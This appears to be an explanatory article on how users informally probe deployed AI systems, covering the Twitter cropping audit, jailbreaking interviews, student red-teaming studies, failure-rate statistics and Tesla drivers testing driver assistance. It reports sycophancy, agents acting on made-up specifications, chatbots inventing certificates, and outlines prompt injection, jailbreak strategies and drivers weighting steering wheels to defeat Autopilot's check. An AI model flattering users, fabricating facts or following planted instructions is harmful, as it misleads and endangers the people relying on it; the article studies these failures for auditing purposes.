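# What users find when they test deployed AI, and the risks of their testing

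## What is informal probing, and how does it differ from organised testing?

Informal probing is the testing that users of a released AI system do on their own initiative and without a protocol. Some are curious or playing, some need to know whether the system can do a job, and some suspect that it has started to go wrong. Developers test their products before release and often pay outsiders to test them too, but users still find failure modes that this testing missed. A failure mode is a recognisable way in which a system goes wrong and that can recur under similar conditions.

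The harm a failure can do depends a good deal on the kind of system. Driver assistance, for example, steers, brakes and accelerates a car while the driver supervises and remains responsible. SAE, the engineering body whose scale the car industry uses, classes this as Level 2. The makers design each system for certain roads, speeds and conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. If the system fails and the driver reacts too late, the car may crash and may injure pedestrians or people in other cars.

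A chatbot replies to its user in text, so its failures do harm mostly through what people go on to believe or do. For example, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) mentions mushroom-foraging books on Amazon, apparently written by AI, that advise readers to identify species by smell or taste, which foraging experts consider life-threatening. Other failures are pleasant to read, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good.

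An agent takes actions for its user, such as editing files, sending mail or buying things. Often nobody checks its work before a mistake does damage. Park and colleagues point out that a shopping agent can buy a product because of a made-up specification. Agents also read web pages and messages from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in that material and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

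### Four ways of arriving at a failure

Some users find a fault by accident. A computer engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the phrase concerned people from certain countries, including Lebanon. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) collected this case and 14 others in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. Probing started only when other users entered the phrase again with different countries, because noticing an error is not itself a test.

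Others set out to check a suspicion. Early in 2026 many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. One of them, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (single actions, such as opening or changing a file). According to InfoQ (2026), Laurenzo found that the agent had become more likely to edit code straight away instead of researching it first. In April Anthropic confirmed three faults in the software around the model, and the programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". Anthropic's account did not verify everything in Laurenzo's report, but the symptoms the two described largely matched.

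Users make a third group of discoveries out of curiosity, and many of these are harmless. For example, users asked ChatGPT for the seahorse emoji, which has never existed, although many people are sure they remember it. The chatbot kept trying to produce one instead of answering that there was none. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Claude did not do much better.

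Some users try to defeat a model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people posted many screenshots of jailbreaks on Twitter and Reddit. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who were doing this kind of probing that winter, including a penetration tester, an artist, several academics and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

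The boundaries are unclear. Most of those 28 people were attacking safeguards, but they did it mainly out of curiosity and for fun, with some concern about what the models might do to others. (The researchers recruited people who posted openly about their attacks, so they were unlikely to find anyone with worse intentions.) A developer who sees only the input cannot tell a bored student from a fraudster. A user's intent also changes during use, as a surprising answer raises a suspicion that the user then tests.

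Some users test models just to choose a product. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Of 51 survey respondents, 82% had done it, and 86% had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The respondents were volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical, so the figures can't be generalised to the public. They do show that people often probe models without looking for failures.

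### Red teaming, audits and beta tests

Three kinds of organised testing can be confused with informal probing. In red teaming, people try to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures. In a formal audit, experts query a system repeatedly and draw conclusions from its outputs, often about bias against some group. In beta testing, a developer gives an unfinished version to outside users and collects their feedback.

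| | Informal probing | Red teaming | Formal audit | Beta testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests? | Each user, often in the middle of something else | The organiser sets the goal; testers devise the attacks | The auditor, in advance | The developer chooses the version; testers mostly just use it |
| Who consents? | The user alone | Developer and testers | The company, unless outsiders audit it uninvited | Developer and testers |
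| Who records the results? | Anyone who keeps a log or posts a screenshot, and often nobody | The organiser | The auditor, along with the method | The developer |
| Who can stop the test? | Each user, for that user's own tests only | The organiser | The auditor | The developer, by withdrawing the version |

The distinction in the table is less clear in practice. Inie and colleagues also call what jailbreakers do red teaming, though they note a consensus that red teaming needs a target goal and cannot be open-ended. The narrower sense is more useful here, because an organiser with a goal knows what to record and when to stop. Some events fall between informal probing and organised testing. Park and colleagues describe one at the DEF CON hacker conference, where the organisers invited people to attack chatbots from several big companies, including OpenAI and Google. Over 2,000 people took part,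 including students and professionals.

Audits vary most in whether the company consents to them. In *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) distinguish between audits that a company runs on itself, audits by experts it pays, and audits by outsiders with no contract, such as journalists or academics. They treat users' joint investigations as a new and much looser form of outsider audit, in which the participants may not share a goal.

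A company can also agree to outside testing in advance. It may publish a disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may report flaws and what happens to the reports. The policy may include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within the stated rules. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws within a published scope.

None of these arrangements obtains the consent of bystanders. This seldom matters for a chatbot, since the person typing is usually the one at risk. But a driver who tests a car's limits on a public road puts everyone nearby at risk, as does a beta test on the same road. An agent with access to a shared mailbox or a company's files poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Unlike an organised test, informal probing can't be called off. A developer can close accounts or switch off a feature, but it has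 no list of who is testing what.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

The best-known description of users' testing comes from Shen and colleagues, who in 2021 defined "everyday algorithm auditing" as the ways users detect, understand or interrogate problematic machine behaviour through day-to-day use of a system. "Everyday" refers to the setting, and the users may be experts. Latanya Sweeney, for example, is a professor of government and technology who began a well-known audit of Google's advertising after a casual search for her own name brought up an advertisement linking it with an arrest record.

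The concept overlaps only partly with informal probing. Shen and colleagues apply "auditing" only to socially harmful behaviour, such as treating people unequally by race, class or gender, so the seahorse emoji test doesn't count. But they do include a user who notices a harmful output and complains without running any test.

They divide the process into four stages. In initiation, one or more users come across a harmful behaviour, usually by accident. In raising awareness, they tell others. In hypothesising and testing, people propose explanations and try inputs that could distinguish between them. Remediation may be press coverage, a lawsuit, a change by the company or a workaround by the users themselves.

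An audit can go through the stages out of order or stall at any of them. Guests on Booking.com who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every item found that the site still computed a score of 2.5 out of 10. They could talk to one another only in their hotel reviews, and the case drew little attention. The evidence was clear, though, and the site eventually lowered the minimum to 1. Business owners on Yelp, who had a discussion forum, suspected that the site hid good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They never proved it, but the dispute led to nearly 700 lawsuits and wide press coverage.

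### Twitter's image cropping, 2020

In 2018, Twitter (now X) began using a machine-learning model to crop photo previews. Twitter had trained the model on records of people's eye movements to predict saliency, meaning how likely a person is to look at a given point first. The software scored points on a grid over each image and cropped around the highest-scoring one.

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, tweeted that the video-call service Zoom was failing to detect a Black colleague's head, and he posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, and the preview still showed only him. Shen and colleagues observe that the discovery was not entirely accidental, because someone already writing about racial bias in one product is well prepared to notice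 it in another.

The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted very tall images with Barack Obama at one end, the Republican senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and white space between. The preview showed McConnell whether he was at the top or the bottom. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that users had retweeted the post more than 76,000 times by 21 September. Li and colleagues collected 17,984 tweets from this audit and three others, and concluded that posts which merely spread the news or expressed anger seemed especially important in getting a response.

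People immediately suggested other explanations. McConnell wore a red tie and Obama a blue one, so Arcieri swapped the ties, but the crop still showed McConnell. Inverting the colours of the image changed the result, as did using a different photograph of Obama with a higher-contrast smile. Those two tests suggest that the model's scores depended on contrast. The model could still be biased, because one that responds to contrast may crop out darker faces more often.

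Other users found evidence against the pattern. The Next Web reported that the journalist Jeremy Merrill tried images of Barack Obama, Raphael Warnock, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, and the supposed preference did not appear. Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, ran 92 pairs of standardised portraits, and the crop landed on the Black face in 52 of them. A fair coin tossed 92 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so the result is weak evidence in either direction. Some people took it as proof that the tool was not racist. Prabhu told VentureBeat that this made him hesitate to go on with a larger test.

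Twitter replied within two days that it had checked for bias before release and found none. On 1 October it gave the details in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). It had run 200 trials for each pair of groups, each with two faces joined in random order. The company said it should have published the method earlier and promised users more control over their previews.

Three of the company's researchers then ran a larger test. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) sampled 10,000 pairs of celebrity photographs for each comparison. The model favoured women over men and, less strongly, white people over Black people. Rappler (2021) reports that the overall results were 8% and 4% away from parity, respectively, where parity means an even chance for each face. A racial bias of that size is easy to miss in 200 trials, where chance alone can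 move the result by about seven percentage points either way. With 10,000 trials, that margin falls to about one point. The smaller sample may therefore explain much of why the company's first check found nothing, although the photographs also differed.

The cause is less settled. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair first, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, which make lighter skin stand out, while Prabhu's 92 trials had used white backgrounds. Yee and colleagues suggested the backgrounds as a possible explanation but added that this would not excuse the disparity.

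In a later audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane took faces from the same collection as the 92 trials but copied the tall format of Arcieri's image. This time the crop kept the white woman over the Black woman in 409 of 500 images, and the white man over the Black man in 294 of 500, so background colour is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They warned that a small change in proportions, lighting or background could transform the results, which would make it easy to produce whatever finding one wanted. They also ran the original picture through two competitors' tools. Google's would have kept Obama, and Apple's would have centred on McConnell's red tie, so the tie theory fits Apple's tool, though it was wrong about Twitter's.

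By May 2021 Twitter had stopped automatically cropping standard-shaped photos in its mobile apps, and users could see how their photos would appear before posting them. The company concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". It later held a contest that paid for further evidence of bias in the cropping model.

In January 2019, twenty months before Madland's post, a user complained that the same tool had cut off both women's heads in a preview of two men and two women. Few people joined in, hardly anyone ran a test, and the complaint led to no change. Yee and colleagues later looked for crops that missed the head and found at most 3 in 100 for either sex. Prabhu and colleagues tested full-length red-carpet photographs of women in front of walls of sponsors' logos and judged that 138 of 336 crops focused on the body instead of the face.

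## Why do users find failures that developers' tests miss, and how much does a user's report prove?

Users find failures that developers' tests miss partly because there are far more users than testers. They also use a system in situations its developers never thought to test, and some of them recognise a wrong answer that a developer would miss. A user's report can prove that a failure happened, but it seldom shows how often such failures happen, because hardly anyone records the uses that went well.

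### The effect of scale

Suppose a chatbot fails in a particular way with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it doesn't fail in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but a billion uses will produce it about 1,000 times.

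*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

A run of tests with no failures still puts a limit on the likely failure rate. Statisticians use the "rule of three": if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. A developer would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

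The rule holds only if the tests resemble a random sample of everything users will do with the system, and questions written by engineers at one company do not. Whoever checks the answers must also recognise a failure when they see one.

Real uses also vary in risk, which the simple formula ignores. Jones and colleagues measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model produces the bad behaviour each time someone runs that query. They found that this probability is low but not zero for many queries, including jailbreak attempts that the model usually refuses. An overall failure rate of one in a million could mean that every query carries the same risk, or that one query in 10,000 fails 1% of the time and the rest never fail. In the second case, a user who repeats one of the bad queries will see the failure about once in a hundred tries, but a developer who runs it once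 to check the user's report will most likely get a normal answer.

Developers can make up for some of the difference in scale by forecasting from smaller tests. Jones and colleagues generated queries designed to get a model to explain how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated how likely each query was to work. On a suitably transformed scale, the highest of these probabilities rise by roughly the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest in a small sample and extended it. In 86% of these tests, forecasts from 900 queries fell within a factor of ten of the true risk among 90,000 queries. Across all the sample sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts for the single worst query underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

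Like the rule of three, the method depends on the small sample and later use containing the same mix of queries. It also forecasts only behaviour the tester has already defined.

### Failures that more of the same tests would not find

Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent many months finding and reducing gender and racial bias in its image-captioning software. The team learned of many other problems only after release, including captions that called mosques and synagogues "churches". More tests for gender and racial bias would not have caught that error, because they did not check how the software labeled buildings. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) notes that many research papers on fairness in captioning were also narrow, looking only at whether the software could tell men from women.

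The captioning case comes from interviews and a survey reported in *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (Holstein et al., 2018). In the survey, 51% of the practitioners said it was at least "very accurate" that their teams often discovered serious issues only after release, despite running user studies. One engineer said in an interview that "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". These are practitioners' impressions from before chatbots were in wide use, and they concern fairness, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all failures testing misses today.

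Sometimes a team knows about a problem but can't recognise the errors itself. Another developer of captioning software told Holstein and colleagues that customers had complained about the system misidentifying celebrities from certain countries. The obvious fix was to add more photographs of them, but the developer, who could recognise Beyoncé but not a star from Taiwan, said nobody on the team knew what these celebrities looked like.

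Some teams have tried to fill such gaps by imagining other people's experiences. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies, all of whom had involved users in testing. One team had written fictional personas to represent the people its recommendation system affected, including Black artists. The team dropped the idea because the personas still contained only what a group of white employees imagined. Automated judges may also need local knowledge. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) compares an AI judge with no particular cultural background to judges told to draw on knowledge of a region, such as its coded insults against religious minorities.

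Users can also do things that developers did not foresee. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, users had taught it to post racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. A developer could have tested for this, but only by guessing that many users would try to corrupt the bot.

Long conversations are harder to test because a chatbot that remembers its user may answer the same question differently for different people. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that auditors usually test a system with no memory of earlier conversations, and so miss harms that build up over months. Cha's example is a user who at first enjoys recommendations of food from their own culture but later comes to see them as stereotyping, though no single recommendation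 would fail a test. Cha reports no experiment, so the paper doesn't show how common such harms are. The point about testing without memory is hard to dispute, though, since a tester with a new account doesn't see what a user with a year of stored conversations sees.

Cha argues that if a personalised system learned what to avoid from each user's reactions, the people whom the default suits least would have to do most of the correcting and disclose the most about themselves.

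Systems and their surroundings also change after release. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-4o became markedly more sycophantic after an update in April 2025. Even without an update, people find new uses for a product, and new slang or news events change what they ask it. Jones and colleagues point out that beta-test data can partly correct for the difference between tests and real use, but not for later changes.

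### What happened when researchers gave users tools

In several studies, researchers have asked ordinary users to look for failures and given them software to help. This differs somewhat from informal probing because the researchers set the task, but it lets them record everything the users tried, which almost never happens outside a study.

The largest collection of reports comes from *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which asked 45 students at an American university to look for harmful or biased output from Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts. After a ten-minute introduction, the students worked alone for 40 minutes. They could enter two prompts side by side, review their earlier results, read examples from past expert audits and see which topics other students had covered. For the next three weeks, they could discuss their findings on a forum.

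They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which involved comparing the output of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until the images for "Indian people" appeared beside them and were of much better quality. Others noticed a problem only when they scrolled back through their earlier prompts. People ordinarily see one result at a time when they use an image generator, so many failures of this sort must go unnoticed.

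The students' coverage was uneven. Of the 205 labels they used to identify the affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students who read more of the expert examples reported more problems per prompt, but many of their reports were direct variations on what they had just read. One student read an example about "professional hairstyles" and then submitted a report about "professional head-shots".

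Users may not draw on their own lives when testing unless someone tells them to. In an earlier stage of the same project, researchers watched 11 people aged 18 to 80 test the image generator while thinking aloud. The participants found more when they tried prompts about places they had lived or jobs they knew, but all except one did so only after the researchers told them to.

Ten industry practitioners read the students' reports and found them useful. But no professional testers did the same task for comparison, so the study can't show how many of the 164 problems a developer would have missed. It also didn't establish how often Stable Diffusion produced any of them.

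Park and colleagues did include a comparison. Their 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, spent 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without it trying to make a shopping chatbot fail. In the assisted round, one AI tool suggested what to type, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's answers, and a third drafted the report. About half the students had the assisted round first.

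The students made 248 attempts without help and judged 11 successful. With help, they made 310 attempts and judged 51 successful. The average success rate per student rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, although 35 of the 71 students had no success in either round. As a group, the unaided students still tried each of the study's 12 attack strategies at least once. So most people are not especially good at finding failures, and a crowd tries many strategies mainly because it has many members.

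Some of the improvement may have come from the way students judged the answers. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the student said it was, and only the assisted students had a tool pointing out failures. That tool flagged something in 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, more than five times as many as the students counted as successes. Some students complained that it flagged harmless answers, but the students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged, and one said that they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". This kind of AI help can therefore produce more and longer reports, with less human judgement behind each.

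Both experiments used students in classrooms, and Park and colleagues' students mostly sent single messages. Neither experiment tested the long, personalised conversations that worry Cha.

### What a count of reports leaves out

A company that receives complaints about its product might want to use them to estimate how often the product fails. The number of genuine reports depends on four things:

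reports = uses × failure rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The third term is the chance that a user who encounters the failure notices it, and the fourth is the chance that a user who notices it tells the company. To calculate the failure rate from the number of reports, the company needs to know the other three terms. It usually knows the number of uses but has only a rough idea of how likely users are to notice the failure and report it.

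Take two imaginary systems. System A gives wrong but plausible answers to factual questions. System B sometimes replies in the wrong language.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a month | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failures | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures that users notice | 1% | 50% |
| Share of noticed failures that users report | 10% | 20% |
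| Reports | 100 | 100 |

If two companies each receive 100 reports, but one company's system fails a hundred times as often as the other's, ranking the systems by number of complaints would make them look equally reliable. Counts of complaints about driver assistance have the same weakness.

Users are least likely to notice a failure that looks like a good answer. Few people complain about flattery, and a user who asks a question because they don't know the answer will have trouble spotting a wrong one. Users' likelihood of reporting a failure also changes over time. After a screenshot spreads, people look for the same failure and report it more readily, so reports can rise steeply while the failure rate stays the same.

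Many people who notice a failure tell someone other than the company. One practitioner told Deng and colleagues that users had looked for the worst thing they could find in the company's models and "made it into a story for social media instead of reporting back to us". The company then doesn't count the failure, even though the public may see it thousands of times.

The public also sees a selected sample of results. Suppose 10,000 people try the same prompt and the model fails 1% of the time. About 100 get a strange answer and may post it, while the other 9,900 have little reason to post. Someone who sees 100 screenshots of the same mistake could easily conclude that the model always makes it. Readers can't work out the failure rate from the screenshots unless they know how many people tried the prompt.

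Small groups are at a particular disadvantage. If speakers of a minority dialect account for one use in a thousand, and the system fails them ten times as often as everyone else, they will still send only about 1% as many reports as all other users combined. A practitioner who worked on language technology described the result to Deng and colleagues as a "vicious cycle" in which the company wanted large-scale evidence before it would pay for research with a new group of users, but there was no such evidence because nobody had studied them. Eight of the 12 practitioners said that, in practice, companies prioritize some users' reports over others'.

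Asking other people to confirm a report can catch mistakes, but it can also make this problem worse. For WeAudit, Deng and colleagues paid 84 online workers to check the students' reports. On average, 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the student had found the output harmful. But in a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm and most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect some of those reports came from students whose group had few members among the checkers. A majority vote would have rejected these reports, which are the kind outsiders find hardest to produce. Practitioners in the earlier interviews had the same worry, and one said the only person who objects is often the one the team most needs to hear from.

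### What can be wrong with a single report

An honest report can still mislead, most simply because chatbot replies are partly random. The same question can get a good answer nine times and a bad one the tenth. If a developer repeats a user's prompt and gets a normal reply, that is very weak evidence against the report. By the rule of three, even 100 normal replies in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

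The system may also have changed between the report and the check. Companies update models, safety filters and the hidden instructions that come before a user's message, often without changing the product's name. The programmers who complained about Claude Code in early 2026 partly ran into this problem, since the faults Anthropic confirmed were in the software around the model. If a user's prompt stops producing a failure after a week, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the failure, the company changed something unrelated, or the failure was rare to begin with.

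The user's wording can also cause the failure. Park and colleagues list strategies for attacking a chatbot that include putting a false claim about a product into a question, and demanding test results or certificates that the chatbot can't have. If the chatbot makes up a certificate, that is a real failure, and a shopper could easily ask for a certificate in good faith. But the exchange doesn't show that the chatbot would invent certificates unprompted. Wording can lead testers too. A practitioner told Deng and colleagues that asking users whether an output was biased against Asians or women might bias what those users found.

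A screenshot usually leaves out things that affected the answer. Earlier in the conversation, the user may have told the chatbot to play a villain or to answer every question wrongly. The chatbot may have stored facts about the user, or the user may have saved standing instructions about tone. Even honest users forget about these settings and may leave them out of a report.

Users sometimes describe an output accurately but misidentify its cause. In 2020, people found that a Google image search for "Jewish baby strollers" returned rows of portable ovens, an allusion to the Holocaust. A Jewish Telegraphic Agency report in the AI Incident Database says that an extremist campaign may have been to blame, although the results made it look as if Google's ranking software had absorbed antisemitism. The harm to someone who saw the results was the same either way, but a company that mistakes a coordinated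 attack for a flaw in its training data will fix the wrong thing.

Finally, some reports are fake. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser and take a screenshot. In May 2024, soon after Google added AI-written summaries to its search results in the United States, users posted many absurd and dangerous answers, some of which were real. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on the company's blog that others had never appeared, including answers about depression, smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. The genuine answers were so strange that readers believed the fake one about depression. The New York Times repeated it and later corrected its article.

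It is hard for outsiders to settle a dispute over whether an AI system produced a reported answer. The company has the records that would show this, but it also has the most to gain from calling the answer a fake. A link to the conversation on the company's own website is better evidence than a screenshot, although it may still leave out the user's stored settings.

### From an anecdote to a measured rate

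A user who wants others to be able to check a finding should record the system's name and version, the date, any settings and the whole conversation. The four practitioners who tried Park and colleagues' system wanted similar records from organised audits. One wanted to repeat a successful attack under the same conditions after a repair, to see whether the repair had worked. Park and colleagues also recommend recording the version of every AI tool used in the audit, because a change in the number of failures may come from a change in the tool that detects them.

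The next step is to run the same input many times, each time in a new conversation, and count every result. It is best to fix the number of runs in advance, because a tester who stops as soon as the failure appears will overestimate the rate. A few runs give only a very rough estimate. If a prompt fails once in five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.5% to 72%. If it fails 20 times in 100 runs, the interval narrows to about 13% to 29%. Some bounty programs likewise pay for a failure only if it recurs reliably.

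Many claims are about a difference, such as a model treating two groups unequally or getting worse since last month. Testing them requires a comparison in which the tester changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The Pakistani student's discovery began with a comparison like this. To measure the difference, a tester would generate a few hundred images for each of the two prompts and have people rate their quality without knowing which prompt produced them.

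Even sizeable differences can be hard to establish. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the attacks suggested by the AI tool worked in 19.1% of 178 attempts, and the students' own attacks in the same round worked in 12.9% of 132. If the two were equally good, a difference at least this large would still turn up by chance about one time in six. Someone who compares two chatbots with ten questions each has almost no chance of detecting a difference of that size.

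All of this measures how often a particular input causes a failure. How often the failure happens in real use also depends on how many people type something similar. If a prompt fails in 30% of runs but only one use in 100,000 resembles it, it accounts for about three failures per million uses. If the prompt is a common question about medicine, the same 30% failure rate is an emergency. Outsiders with enough patience can measure how often a prompt fails, but only the company, or someone with access to its records, can measure how often the failure happens in real use.

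A report is also more useful when it includes the failed attempts. Park and colleagues' display for practitioners showed unsuccessful attacks alongside successful ones, so readers could see how many attempts each finding took. Users who post their discoveries almost never mention their failed attempts, though doing so would take one extra sentence.

### When one confirmed case is enough

Still, one confirmed case proves that a failure is possible, and that is enough for many decisions. In 2015, a couple of months after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Nobody knew how often the app did this, but Google didn't need a failure rate before acting. Its immediate response was to apologise, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

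The reply is strongest when the harm is serious, the case arose in ordinary use and the system has very many users. A failure that one person meets in ordinary use will probably happen to others. If the failure could injure someone, the company should act before it has measured anything, for instance by switching off the feature while it investigates.

A user's report is weaker evidence when the failure took a long and contrived prompt to produce. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a model will do many undesirable things if someone asks often enough, so the mere possibility of a failure may not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A single case can refute a company's claim that its system never does something, but it can't show that the system does it often, that a competitor's system is safer or that last month's version was better. These are the claims that people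 most often attach to a screenshot.

To decide what to repair, a company that acts on one case still needs to know how far the problem extends. Practitioners told Holstein and colleagues that they had trouble telling whether a complaint was a one-off or a sign of a systematic problem. Some teams preferred local patches, such as blocking particular outputs, because they feared the side effects of a larger change. Those patches were sometimes unfair to other users. A patch can also last for years. According to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database, *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), Google Photos still could not find gorillas eight years after Alciné's report, even in pictures of gorillas.

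## What have drivers found by testing driver assistance on public roads?

Tesla owners have found that the company's driver assistance sometimes runs red lights, enters oncoming lanes and goes straight from turn lanes. They complained to the US safety regulator, which opened an investigation in October 2025 and has not announced a result. Other failures were discovered only through crashes, because drivers had little chance of noticing them beforehand. Most of the public evidence concerns Tesla, which spent years giving unfinished software to its customers.

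### How Tesla's customers became testers

Tesla designed its older system, Autopilot, for highways, where it keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends this to ordinary streets, where it also changes lanes, turns at junctions and follows a route. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver has to supervise even FSD, despite its name.

Tesla released FSD Beta, a test version of Full Self-Driving, to a small number of owners in October 2020. According to *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the company first picked people such as presidents of Tesla owners' clubs, YouTubers and influencers. It later admitted drivers with high safety scores, which it calculated from their driving. About 160,000 people had access in 2022. That November Tesla opened the beta to every customer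 in North America who had paid for FSD, and in 2024 it replaced "Beta" in the name with "Supervised". By March 2026, Tesla was inviting the public to try FSD on demonstration drives without speaking to any staff, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026).

The early users had good reason to think of themselves as testers. Tesla warned them by email that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them that the car would send driving data to the company. Using FSD Beta was also hard work. One owner told Nordhoff and colleagues about an 11-mile round trip to work with 43 disengagements, in which the system hands control to the driver or the driver takes it back. Another described using the software as "more like a job". Others compared it to a drunk toddler or a teenager learning to drive.

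### What owners told interviewers in 2022

Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers over Zoom between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. They recruited on Reddit, Discord, Twitter, Tesla forums and similar places. Most of the drivers (91%) were men, and 30% were engineers. About four in five had FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot.

These drivers were not typical motorists, since they had chosen to buy a Tesla, most had passed Tesla's selection for the beta, and all had volunteered to be interviewed. Nordhoff and colleagues expected them to be more enthusiastic than other drivers and perhaps more willing to take risks. But people may play down dangerous driving when a researcher is recording them.

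In the interviews, 48 drivers described using Autopilot outside its operational design domain, for example on town streets, roundabouts or roads without markings. Some wanted to see whether it would work there. Others trusted it too much or didn't know its limits, including one who at first used it on streets without realising it was meant for highways. The study doesn't break the 48 down by motive, so we can't tell how many were testing.

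Hands-free driving came up in 21 interviews. Autopilot checks that the driver is holding the wheel by measuring the turning force on it, and several drivers had found that a weight on the wheel could pass this check. One attached a tungsten bar with Velcro. Another worked out how much weight would pass the check without switching Autopilot off, and used a coin purse holding three stacks of 50 pennies. This is also informal probing, and it most resembles jailbreaking a chatbot, because the driver experiments on a safeguard to get around it.

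Nine drivers said that FSD Beta had changed where they drove. One used an app to pick random destinations from a couple of hundred local addresses, and spent evenings driving between them looking for situations that the car got wrong. Another went out at 6:30 on a Sunday morning, when nobody was around. A third repeated planned routes to see whether the software had improved. Repeating a route is a better test than random driving because the road stays the same, although traffic and light still vary.

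The Sunday-morning driver and the one with the planned routes also used weights to defeat Autopilot's steering-wheel check. Drivers treated Autopilot and FSD Beta differently. With Autopilot, 46 drivers described taking their eyes off the road, and one claimed to have gone 44 miles without looking up. Nordhoff and colleagues found no such pattern with FSD Beta, which 25 drivers said made driving more work. Owners may have watched FSD Beta closely because it often went wrong. If so, drivers will become worse at catching failures as a system improves, and the remaining failures will surprise them more.

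These counts include only people who raised a subject in answer to broad questions, such as a request to describe their experience with the two systems. Others may have done the same things without mentioning them, so 48 out of 103 can't be turned into a percentage of Tesla owners. A single researcher sorted the answers into categories and dropped any category that fewer than five people had mentioned.

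Drivers can also mistake correct behaviour for a failure. One was puzzled when Autopilot braked at a junction on a green light, until another car crossed in front at high speed. If no other car had appeared, the driver would probably have remembered it as "phantom braking", the owners' term for braking with no apparent cause. Another driver switched the system off when the car signalled and started to leave the highway, then looked at the map and saw that it was the right exit.

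### The risk to drivers themselves

Nordhoff and colleagues mainly asked what drivers did. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) uses those interviews and other published research to discuss what puts the drivers of Level 2 cars at risk. Mukherjee and colleagues call these drivers "vulnerable", a term road-safety research usually reserves for pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car. The drivers are responsible for the car's behaviour but often lack the training or information to predict it.

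They borrow the bioethicist Florencia Luna's idea that vulnerability comes in layers, which circumstances can add or remove. For a driver, these layers might include a system that doesn't explain what it is about to do, rules that require no training in supervising it, and unclear liability after a crash. Bad weather or tiredness would add more.

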